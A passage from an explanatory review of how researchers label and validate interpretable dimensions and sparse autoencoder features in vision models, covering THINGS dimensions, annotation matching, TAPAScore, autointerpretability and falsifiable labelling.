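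The single-dimension task differs from the reconstruction task in several ways at once. It shows coordinates separately, keeps the examples apart from the question, and gives feedback only after an answer. Ross and colleagues designed it with these weaknesses on purpose, so the comparison cannot identify which of them made people perform worse. It therefore does not show that people can learn an axis only by moving sliders for the whole code. A study could test this by letting people move a single slider freely, then hiding the decoder's output and asking them to choose the picture that a further movement would produce.

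### Naming the dimensions of everyday objects

Many models that process photographs have no decoder, so researchers cannot make traversals. Instead, they collect the images with the highest values on a dimension and ask people what the images have in common. Psychologists have used this method extensively with THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

The dimensions come from an odd-one-out task. A participant sees three objects, such as a hammer, a drill and a banana, and picks the one least like the others. A program then assigns each object a short list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension, and adjusts them to predict these choices. If the hammer and the drill both get a high number on one dimension and the banana does not, the numbers predict that people will pick the banana. Nobody specifies what the dimensions should mean.

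*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* reports that its dimensions are highly reproducible and can be read as degrees of category membership, function or appearance. Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, present them as core dimensions of how people think about objects. According to Hebart (2025), in *Multidimensional Representations of Objects in Brain and Behavior*, 49 dimensions are largely enough to describe people's judgments of how similar objects are.

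The approach also works within narrower domains. *Core dimensions of human material perception* derives 36 dimensions, with labels such as "green" and "repetitive", from 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials. In *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, participants gave consistent labels to dimensions derived from judgments of objects that people handle, such as tools.

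These dimensions all summarise people's own judgments, so it is not very surprising that people can name many of them. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, extended the method to the image-recognition network VGG16, treating it as a participant. For each of 20 million triplets, they found the two images with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out. These choices yielded 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from 4.7 million human judgments.

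Twelve people then named the network's dimensions. For each one they saw a grid of 30 images, with the highest values in the top row and lower values in each row below, down to the 32nd percentile from the top. Each person could give up to five labels, and the researchers displayed the six most frequent as a word cloud. The results included "food-related", "round" and "green". A word cloud shows which labels were most common, but not what share of the twelve people gave them. "Round" would still be the largest word if five people wrote it and the other seven each wrote something different.

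The study's agreement figures come from a different task, in which two experts from the laboratory sorted the dimensions in two ways without knowing whether each came from people or from a network. They agreed 81.86% of the time on whether a dimension was visual, semantic (about what the objects are), mixed or unclear, and 90.00% of the time on whether it reflected a single concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable. Agreement was high, but two experts can agree that a dimension reflects a single concept and still name that concept differently. Overall, the experts found the network's dimensions less interpretable than the human ones.

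Mahner and colleagues gave each of the 68 human dimensions the existing label of the most strongly correlated dimension from the 2020 study, instead of asking people to name them all. The weaker the correlation, the less reliable the borrowed label. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, about a fifth of the variance in one dimension is not shared with the other.

### Where a name from the top images fails

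Mahner and colleagues checked the labels of the network's dimensions in three ways. Heatmaps showed that each dimension responded to parts of a photograph that fit its label. A generative model produced new images with very high values on the dimensions, and their content seemed to match the labels. Changing an object's colour, shape or background mostly shifted the dimensions' values in the expected direction.

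A direct comparison with the human dimensions was less favourable. The researchers paired each human dimension with the network dimension most strongly correlated with it, then looked for images with a high value on one and a low value on the other. In the animal-related pair, the human dimension was high for animals in general, but the network's was very low for some animals and also high for natural objects, cages and mesh. In a string-related pair, the network's dimension included objects that are not string-like, perhaps because it responds to thin, curved shapes.

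The best pairs had correlations of up to 0.80, so one dimension accounts for at most 64% of the variance in the other. The images with the highest values on both dimensions looked similar, so someone who saw only those images could label both dimensions "animals". Further tests with images of a cage holding a low-resolution bird and an empty cage would show whether an image must contain an animal to get a high value on the network's dimension. More generally, people who name a dimension from its top images learn little about the images in the middle, or about members of the named category that get a low value.

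### Sorting 1,059 dimensions

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (May 2026) asked more broadly for how many dimensions people can see any shared property. They applied 162 vision models to 22,248 THINGS images and reduced each model's pattern of similarities to 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100. To avoid asking about near duplicates, they grouped the dimensions into 1,059 clusters and chose one representative from each.

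For each representative dimension, online participants saw the 64 images with the highest values, with at most one image per kind of object. They chose one of four descriptions:

- semantic, if the images shared an object category or a concept
- visual, if they shared a colour, texture or shape but no clear concept
- both
- neither

Each participant sorted 15 dimensions, and eight people were assigned to each dimension. The researchers kept the 432 of 570 participants who passed an attention check.

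The median participant agreed with the majority's choice on 67% of dimensions. When the researchers split the raters of each dimension into two random halves, the halves chose the same majority label in 57% of splits for the median dimension. That figure is low partly because only about six raters per dimension remained after the exclusions, leaving three in each half. If each rater independently picked the prevailing label 65% of the time, both halves would have a majority for it about 52% of the time. The labels would probably be more stable with more raters.

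Agreement also depended on the kind of dimension:

| Majority label | Median agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.77 |
| Visual | 0.49 |
| Semantic | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.35 |

Raters agreed most when they saw nothing in common among the images. For dimensions in the "both" group, dissenting raters mostly chose either "semantic" or "visual", in nearly equal numbers, which suggests that they noticed different parts of a real mixture. Dissenters on visual dimensions most often chose "neither", so some people may miss a shared texture that others see easily.

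The experiment measures whether people recognise a shared property and what broad kind they think it is, but not what they would call it. Two people who choose "semantic" for the same grid may be thinking of "pets" and "mammals". Because each grid shows only one image per kind of object, raters could also miss a very narrow dimension. If a dimension responded only to bananas, its grid would contain one banana and 63 weaker matches, and raters might reasonably choose "neither". With 50 dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object, such cases are probably rare.

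The researchers also measured how consistently each dimension recurs in the other 161 models. Raters chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions that recurred least and for only 4% of those that recurred most. They rated 80% of the most recurrent dimensions as semantic or both. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment on 2,098 dimensions from earlier layers, although few from the earliest layers were semantic. People are thus more likely to be able to interpret a dimension that many models share. Mahner and colleagues (2026) caution that their models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful and that the images show everyday objects, so the result may not hold for other kinds of model or image.

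The dimensions found in few models, most of which looked meaningless to raters, contributed about as much to reproducing a model's similarities between images as the widely shared ones. The researchers measured a dimension's importance by removing it and recording how much worse the remaining ones reproduced those similarities. Across all 8,100 dimensions, this importance had almost no correlation with how widely a dimension recurred across models (0.01). Describing a model only by the dimensions that people can name would therefore leave out much of what determines which images the model treats as similar.

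## How well do labels hold for features of large vision models?

CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, turns each image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. So does DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels. Neither has a decoder, so there are no traversals to inspect. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than its embedding has numbers, so it gives each feature its own direction in the embedding space, and these directions overlap.

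Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions. One SAE can produce thousands of features, too many to study closely, so researchers rely heavily on labels and scores that a program can compute.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the embeddings of a finished model, which they leave unchanged. For an embedding x, it calculates

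z = σ(W(x − b))

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_L d_L

Each number in z is the activation of one feature, and the function σ sets many of these numbers to zero. Every feature has a direction d. To reconstruct the embedding, the SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to a fixed offset b. The set of directions is the dictionary, and L is its size.

A β-VAE compresses an image into a few numbers. An SAE usually has more features than the embedding has numbers, but it can use only some of them at a time. Some SAEs are trained to minimize the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation. A TopK SAE instead keeps the K largest activations and discards the rest. With K = 32 and a dictionary of 4,096 features, it rebuilds the embedding of a photograph of a bird on a branch from 32 directions. If branches appear in many photographs, a direction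 for branches helps reconstruct all of their embeddings.

This is a reason to expect features to track things that recur, but no term in the training objective compares a feature with a concept. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a dictionary can be large, sparsely used and made of nearly perpendicular directions without matching anything that people recognise.

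Features can also divide the world differently than people do. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes three known failures. In feature splitting, several features together represent one concept, so "striped belly" might need one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In feature absorption, a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific feature covers, so a "dog" feature might not activate for huskies because a "husky" feature does. In feature composition, concepts that usually occur together merge into one feature.

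### Labels from the strongest images

Researchers usually label an SAE feature in the same way as the THINGS dimensions, by looking for what its most activating images share. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The SAE had 8,192 features and received a separate list of activations for each cell, or patch, of a 7 × 7 grid over the image. Sharma saved the 50 patches that activated each feature most. The test set had about 1,000 images, and so about 49,000 patches, so each label is based on the top 0.1% of patches.

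One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, but some of its top 50 patches showed the area around an engine, and all 50 came from Boeing 737s. The label "landing gear" would omit the engines and cover other aircraft as well. Sharma's description mentions both the engines and the 737. It is accurate for those 50 patches, but "rear landing gear or engine region of a 737" is hardly a concept that people use.

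A program can also choose the label. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, the program can compare a feature's direction with the embedding of each word in a vocabulary and pick the nearest. This procedure always returns a word, even when none in the vocabulary fits well. Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) label axes this way in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*. Their method, CEDAR, is an alternative to SAEs that rotates the embedding instead of enlarging it, so that a few coordinates hold most of the information about each image. One axis received the label "lure", but the images with the highest values on it show caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" would seem to fit better.

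In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the scoring of units against annotated concepts. For each unit of an image-recognition network, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared these with the regions annotators had outlined for each of 1,197 concepts. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two sets of regions cover. A unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, a low threshold. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to classify places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. Randomly rotating that layer's 256 axes reduced the number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%, although rotation preserves the layer's information. So this network's own axes were closer to human concepts than arbitrary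 directions were. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will score badly if it responds to a concept missing from the annotations.

### Matching features to annotated attributes

Klotz and colleagues apply the same idea to SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. They use CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as belly pattern, and COCO, photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They treat a feature as present in an image if its activation is above zero, and compare this with the annotation using the F1 score:

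F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the feature + images with the attribute)

Suppose that 20 of 100 birds have striped bellies. One feature is active for 12 birds, ten of them striped, so its F1 score for stripes is 20/32 = 0.63. Another is active for ten different birds, eight of them striped, so its F1 is 16/30 = 0.53. If we label a bird striped when either feature is active, we label 22 birds, 18 of them correctly, and the F1 rises to 36/42 = 0.86.

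Klotz and colleagues look for such combinations with an automatic procedure that picks the best single feature, sets aside the images it covers, picks the feature that best matches the remaining striped birds, and stops when F1 no longer improves. For every type of SAE tested, sets of up to three features matched the annotations better than single features did. When the procedure could pick up to 20 features per attribute from one SAE, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer. A name such as "striped belly" may therefore suit a small group of features better than any one of them.

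Labelling starts with a feature and looks for a matching concept. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) treats the reverse, finding the features for a given concept, as a separate task. Someone who wants to remove horses from an image generator's output, for example, needs the features for "horse". ESSI ranks the features by how much more active they are on horses than on other objects, then looks for the smallest set that gives a simple classifier 95% of the accuracy it would have with all the features. The set can contain up to 64 features, and none of them has to mean "horse" by itself.

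A high F1 can be misleading. A feature that is active in every image gets an F1 of 0.67 for any attribute that half the images have. A larger dictionary also offers more chances of an accidental match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. Even the best SAEs scored well below classifiers trained on the embeddings to detect each attribute, so the embeddings contain information about these attributes that the matched features do not capture.

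### Changing one attribute

A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled object. For "sports ball" in COCO, the four images that most strongly activated the matched feature all had to do with tennis, and one contained no visible ball. The feature may respond to tennis rather than balls. One can test this by removing the ball from an image and leaving everything else in place.

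Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images for such tests with Flux2, an image-editing model. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, one kind of object disappears. The researchers checked every scene they kept. For the birds, they mainly checked pairs that a classifier had flagged, and estimate that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs contain errors.

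Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond. Let m_add be 1 if at least one feature matched to the added attribute is active, and 0 otherwise. Let m_rem be the same for the attribute that the edit removes. For each pair,

δ_add = m_add(after) − m_add(before)

δ_rem = m_rem(after) − m_rem(before)

and over all pairs,

TAPAScore = average δ_add − average δ_rem

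For example, suppose ten edits each replace a solid breast with a striped one. The "striped" features switch on in six pairs, switch off in one and stay the same in three, so the average δ_add is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. The "solid" features switch off in four pairs and stay the same in six, so the average δ_rem is −0.4. The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, and a perfect response would give 2. For the everyday scenes, the edits only remove objects and δ_add is set to zero, so the maximum is 1. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

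The score counts only whether a feature switches on or off, so a fall in activation from 5 to 0.1 does not change it. This suits an attribute that is either present or absent, such as a striped breast, but would miss most of what matters for a graded property such as size. Klotz and colleagues ignore activation strength on purpose, because they consider a feature poorly disentangled if different strengths stand for different concepts.

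Klotz and colleagues also checked features matched to attributes that an edit was meant to leave unchanged. These sets of features switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. The team calls these rates low, but 21% is substantial if a label is meant to cover only one attribute. Faulty edits may account for part of it.

### Comparison with untrained SAEs

Interpretability scores should fall when there is nothing to interpret. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. The matching score fell clearly in both controls, and TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero.

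Other scores did worse. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are, barely distinguished the three conditions. A score that tests how well features predict attributes failed on the birds but not on the scenes. A third, which measures whether neighbouring images in the original embedding stay neighbours in the SAE's code, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. This is not very surprising, since a random transformation can keep similar embeddings close together without giving any of its axes a meaning people can name.

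These controls are good evidence that the matches in trained SAEs are not just chance results of having many features to choose from. They do not confirm that any particular label is correct, because a feature for tennis would also match "sports ball" much better than a random feature does.

### Why larger dictionaries can match better and respond worse

For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. On the everyday scenes, both scores rose until the dictionary reached about 512 to 1,024 features. Beyond that, the matching score stayed high, but TAPAScore fell for three of the four types of SAE, in one case only at 4,096 features.

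One likely reason is that a larger dictionary has room for narrow features that correlate with an attribute without depending on it. Suppose that 30 of 100 birds have striped breasts, and that 25 of these are the only sparrows in the set. A feature for sparrows then has an F1 of 50/55 = 0.91 for "striped breast". The feature stays on when an edit removes a sparrow's stripes and stays off when an edit adds stripes to a gull, because neither edit changes whether the bird is a sparrow. It therefore contributes zero to TAPAScore. Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE does not reveal this problem, because sparrows and stripes do occur together in the photographs.

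Overfitting is another possible reason. Two types of SAE reconstructed new bird images less accurately as their dictionaries grew, which suggests that they had fitted details of the training images. The edited pictures may also look slightly unnatural. A classifier trained on the original bird photographs to recognise the attributes had an F1 of 0.58 on unedited photographs but 0.42 on edited ones. This difference might affect narrow features more than broad ones. One could test the sparrow explanation by checking whether the matched features in large dictionaries follow species.

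The decline is also not universal. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones, responded best to object removal at 2,048 features, though their scores were lower overall. With DINOv2 embeddings the decline was milder, and for birds the Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes.

Klotz and colleagues recommend using dictionaries of moderate size and reporting TAPAScore along with the matching score. Their results support the second recommendation more strongly. Across SAE types and sizes, the two scores rose together on the birds, but on the scenes they were almost unrelated for sets of features and negatively related for single features. A good match with the annotations therefore doesn't reliably predict how a feature responds when the attribute changes.

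### Automated scores without annotations

Most image collections have no list of attributes for every picture. For these, Chiaburu and colleagues adapt an autointerpretability score that researchers first used on language models. It tests whether a written explanation of a feature is good enough to predict the feature's activations:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, write a caption for each of the 16 patches.
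2. Find the ten images in which the feature is most active. For five of them, give the captions and activations to Gemma, a language model, and ask for the visual concept that causes high activation.
3. Give Gemma this explanation and the captions of ten other images, namely the remaining five and five random ones. Ask it to predict the feature's activation for each patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This is the feature's score.

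A label can score highly and still be incomplete. Gemma labeled one feature of an SAE trained on bird photographs as responding to green vegetation, and the label's score, a correlation, was 0.76. But among the patches used to produce the label, one captioned as a blue and white sky had an activation of 6 out of 10, while a grassy field had 5. Unless the caption was wrong, the feature also responds to some patches of sky.

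Captions contain relevant information. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled them among the patches, the average score for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

To compare the score with human judgment, the researchers asked 21 people to explain two features from images and then predict each feature's activations in ten new images. Sixteen gave usable explanations. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and true activations.

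| Feature | Gemma | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Gemma tended to predict well on the same images as people did. The correlation was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Both features have ordinary names, so the study cannot show whether people and Gemma would agree about a feature that is harder to describe.

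Chiaburu and colleagues scored 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three SAE types, three vision models and three image collections. All 27 reconstructed the embeddings well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variance, but their average autointerpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction is therefore little assurance that the features can be explained.

### Do common scores agree?

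The abstract of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* states that established interpretability metrics correlate neither with one another nor with the autointerpretability score. The results are less sweeping. Three pairs of metrics had correlations beyond 0.6 in size, which Chiaburu and colleagues treat as high. All three pairs involve the same three properties:

- the share of features that are active at once
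- how far the dictionary's directions lie from real embeddings
- how similar the two most similar directions are

As expected, SAEs with fewer active features had directions closer to real embeddings. But they also had more pairs of similar directions, whereas under the theory behind SAEs, sparse activity and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together.

The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other metric. The table averages the published results for each type of SAE to show how much the two scores disagree. "Standard" SAEs penalize activation, and "matching pursuit" SAEs choose their active features one at a time.

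| Type of SAE | Features active at once | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The matching pursuit SAEs have the lowest monosemanticity and the highest autointerpretability. Part of the explanation may lie in the formula that Chiaburu and colleagues give for monosemanticity. For n images, it is

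MS = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ aᵢ aⱼ Sᵢⱼ

where aᵢ is the feature's activation for image i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j, and the sum covers all pairs of different images. Suppose that a feature is fully active for 100 of 10,000 images, and that these 100 are as similar as possible. The sum is then 100 × 99 = 9,900, and the score is only about 0.0001. A feature that is fully active for every image gets the average similarity of the whole collection, perhaps 0.3. This formula therefore favours features that are often active, even if they distinguish nothing. Dividing by the sum of aᵢaⱼ instead of by n(n − 1) would remove this advantage. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, the disagreement between the two scores is weak evidence about interpretability itself.

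Results can also depend on how many features are active at once. A TopK SAE in this study had about 2,460 of its 12,288 features active for each patch, whereas Klotz and colleagues normally allowed 32. When they varied the number for a dictionary of 1,024 features, matching on the birds was best with 16 or 32 active and fell sharply above that. The low autointerpretability of the TopK SAEs may therefore come from having so many active features, so it should not count against TopK SAEs in general.

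The autointerpretability score is also limited because the explanation and the captions are text. A feature that people can see but have no words for would probably get a low score, and so would a feature for a fine texture that the captions leave out. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may come from the captions or the language model rather than the feature.

### What people choose

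Kubaty and colleagues asked people to judge the words that two methods, CEDAR and a Matryoshka SAE, attach to images. In one study, 23 participants saw eight images, each with two lists of five words, and tended to prefer CEDAR's list. In another, 22 participants saw six words for each image, three from each method, and selected every word they found relevant. In most cases they selected none or one of the SAE's three words, while they more often selected two or three of CEDAR's.

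An example from the same paper suggests why. For a photograph of a dog, the SAE's words included "marley" and "petrol", while CEDAR's included "dog", "husky" and "wolf".

The studies show that many of the SAE's labels were poor descriptions of those images, but not why. The feature may have responded to unrelated things, or it may have responded to something clear that the program labeled with the wrong word. Asking people to label the same features from their most activating images would help distinguish these cases. The studies also tested whether a word suits an image, which doesn't establish that the word accurately describes what the feature responds to. "Dog" is a relevant word for a photograph of a dog even if the feature behind it also responds to cats.

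### Would another training run find the same features?

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose report the finding stated in their title, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites their paper and two others as evidence that repeated runs yield different dictionaries and activations. Chiaburu and colleagues also cite it, with work by Korznikov and colleagues, among recent papers that find that sparse autoencoders learn fragile or unreliable concepts.

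In one run, an SAE might learn separate features for yellow heads and yellow throats, while in another it learns one feature for yellow and others for heads and throats. Both versions could reconstruct the embeddings about equally well, much as rotated factors fit the same images in the impossibility theorem. A person could correctly label the features of both and still end up with two different lists of labels.

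So an unstable feature can have an accurate label, but the label describes a feature of one particular SAE. Calling it "CLIP's feature for yellow heads" implies that the feature belongs to CLIP, and one SAE is not enough evidence for that. A researcher could train several SAEs with different random seeds and check whether each has a feature with a similar direction and similar activations. If so, the feature is less likely to be a product of one run. The research on dimensions shared by many vision models, described in the last section, gives some reason to expect that recurring features will also be easier for people to interpret.

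### Features that no list contains

Pach and colleagues, who introduced the monosemanticity score, defend SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Chiaburu and colleagues report that Pach's team validated the score in an experiment with people, and that the team's SAEs scored roughly between 0.1 and 0.6. In their own later study, Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs, which scored at most 0.11. These lower scores do not refute the earlier result, because they trained their SAEs on patches, while Pach's team used embeddings of whole images.

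The score could still be useful for finding the clearest features within a trained SAE, even though its average hardly changes when the SAE is untrained. Klotz and colleagues averaged it over all the features of an SAE, and they note that it was not designed for that.

There is also some evidence that SAE features are easier to explain than the coordinates of the original embedding, though the result depends on the score used. For one SAE trained on the final layer of a DINO model, Chiaburu and colleagues found an average autointerpretability of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the original coordinates. The monosemanticity score, however, was higher for the original coordinates (0.060) than for the SAE features (0.050).

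A stronger defence is that a feature can be clear to people and still match the annotations badly. The features matched to CUB's "orange upperparts" attribute were also highly active for birds with orange underparts, and three of their four top images counted as errors. "Orange bird" would be a reasonable label for these features. The errors come from judging a general colour feature by an attribute that concerns one part of the body.

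Other features may be missing from any list because nobody has a word for them. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of the features they could not match capture low-level or background properties that matter to the model. Matching features to annotations and scoring them with captions both underrate such features. The monosemanticity score avoids this because it doesn't use words, but it relies on a second vision model to measure how similar images are, and those measurements may differ from people's judgments. A recognition test would avoid this problem by showing people some of a feature's top images and asking them to pick out others from a mixed set.

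## How should a researcher justify a label?

A recognition test shows whether people can see what a feature's images have in common. A researcher who labels the feature also predicts how it will respond to images that nobody has looked at. To justify the label, the researcher has to test that prediction on images where it could fail.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and show how to strengthen a hypothesis about neurons that respond selectively to one feature. The weakest version is that such neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague. A slightly better version predicts that a network contains selective neurons, but finding some would reveal little about what they do. The strong version predicts that switching off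 a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, by an amount proportional to the neuron's selectivity. It also includes the rival hypothesis that networks store curves in directions spread over many neurons, in which case removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

A researcher can strengthen a label by making it a specific prediction that measurements could easily disprove. For example, "axis 4 represents colour" rules out almost nothing, so a researcher could replace it with "raising axis 4 by 1 shifts the wall's hue by about 30 degrees and the cube's hue by less than 3". If that prediction holds, it also excludes the rival label "lighting", because a change in lighting would shift the cube's hue too.

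According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim about a fault inside a model requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure. For a label, the criteria should be numerical limits that the researcher sets before the test. Each of the five claims behind a label needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Result that would refute it |
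|---|---|---|
| The axis changes this property | Traversals from randomly chosen starting images; encoder values for new images in which only the property differs | The property stays the same, or changes the wrong way, in more scenes than the limit allows |
| The axis changes nothing else | Measurements of other properties along the same traversals; encoder values for images in which only something else differs | Another property, or the encoder's value, shifts by more than the limit |
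| People agree on what changes | Descriptions by people who have not seen the label | Agreement below the limit |
| The axis matches a concept | Images for which the label and its nearest rivals lead to different predictions | A rival predicts the values better, or the values do not rise or fall steadily with the concept |
| A model uses the axis | The model's output before and after someone changes the value on the axis | The output stays the same |

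A network may still use a concept even if switching off a neuron that tracks it has little effect. Leavitt and Morcos mention a neuron that became known for tracking sentiment in text. When other researchers switched it off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well, possibly because it stored the same information elsewhere. This result is evidence against the network depending on that neuron, but not against it using sentiment.

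### Naming without prompts

The researcher should write down the label and its limits before looking at any test images. Otherwise, a label such as "background colour" can easily be stretched to cover whatever the new images show. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people read their own expectations into inkblots. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) advise testing a label on data that were not used to write it.

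Other people should then describe the axis in their own words, without seeing the researcher's label or a list of options. A list can create agreement by leaving out words that some participants would have chosen. Someone who does not know the researcher's label should group the answers using a rule written in advance, since "wall colour" and "colour of the background" may or may not mean the same thing.

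The naming study also needs controls, because people find patterns easily. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model whose code for a sentence has 768 coordinates, or neurons. Annotators saw sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated one neuron, some contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction, and some contained sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the randomly picked sets.

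The difference between 80% and 14% suggests that the patterns were mostly real. But random mixtures of neurons seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a special unit of the model. Annotators also differed in how readily they found patterns, averaging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

In the image network that Bau and colleagues studied, rotating the axes greatly reduced the number of concepts that individual units detected. Other image models may behave differently, so a researcher running a naming study can test whether the axes are special in their own model by including traversals along random directions. If people name these as consistently as traversals along the axes, a label may still describe its axis correctly, but the researcher has no reason to call that axis one of the model's natural units.

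### New images, including ordinary ones

The same study shows why researchers should test a label on more than one collection of text. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking documents or business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

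"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the false impression that a direction encodes a single, simple concept partly to how sentences are arranged in the model's representation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The ten sentences furthest along a direction often come from one neighbourhood, so people end up labelling what that neighbourhood has in common instead of what the direction encodes.

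A better test uses the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within single collections, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. This is still far more than expected by chance, so some directions do keep a meaning across collections, but most of the patterns did not hold in all four.

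Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest looking for the same illusion in images, which they did not test. A researcher could compare the images that score highest on a feature in two unrelated collections. If they are orange birds in one and traffic cones in the other, "orange" is a better candidate for the label than "bird" or "cone".

Labels can also fail on ordinary images within a single collection. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested five automatic labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image-recognition networks. Raters marked the images that showed the concept in the label, and the researchers correlated these marks with the neuron's activations, using a sample that represented all the images. The best method's labels had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others averaged 0.12 to 0.16. At a correlation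 of 0.19, a label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation.

Errors by the raters probably explain part of this. The best method was also the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers suspect that methods based on the most activating images produce labels too specific for the lower activations, but they did not test this separately.

Rating errors do more harm when a concept is rare. Raters in this study were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images, one rater would correctly mark about 87 of them but would also mark about 1,287 of the other 9,900, so only 6% of the marks would be right. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with an estimate of how likely the concept was to appear before any ratings. If that estimate is 1%, an image marked by two independent raters still has only a 31%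 chance of showing the concept.

Cost is a poor reason to check a label only against the top images. Having three people rate every image would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers instead showed raters more of the images likely to be informative, and gave those images less weight in the calculation to correct for the imbalance. With two raters and 90 images, this cost $0.72 per label, with an expected error of roughly 12% to 16% in the correlation.

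### Comparing a label with its nearest rivals

A label can match many images and still be too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active for pets. Of their six test images, it is active for the two dogs and the cat but not for the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap |
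|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a researcher checks only the active images, "animal" seems as good a label as "pet". If they check only the images that fit each label, "dog" and "cat" seem perfect too. Only "pet" has perfect overlap between the active images and the images that fit the label. This overlap is the Network Dissection score, counted in images instead of image area.

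Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels, covering the methods of 19 earlier studies. They took labels that fitted well and made them worse, either by removing the label from a random half of its images or by adding it to random images until twice as many images had it. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five scores reliably did: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, overlap, and the area under the precision–recall curve. The common method of asking people whether a label fits the top images never detected the added images.

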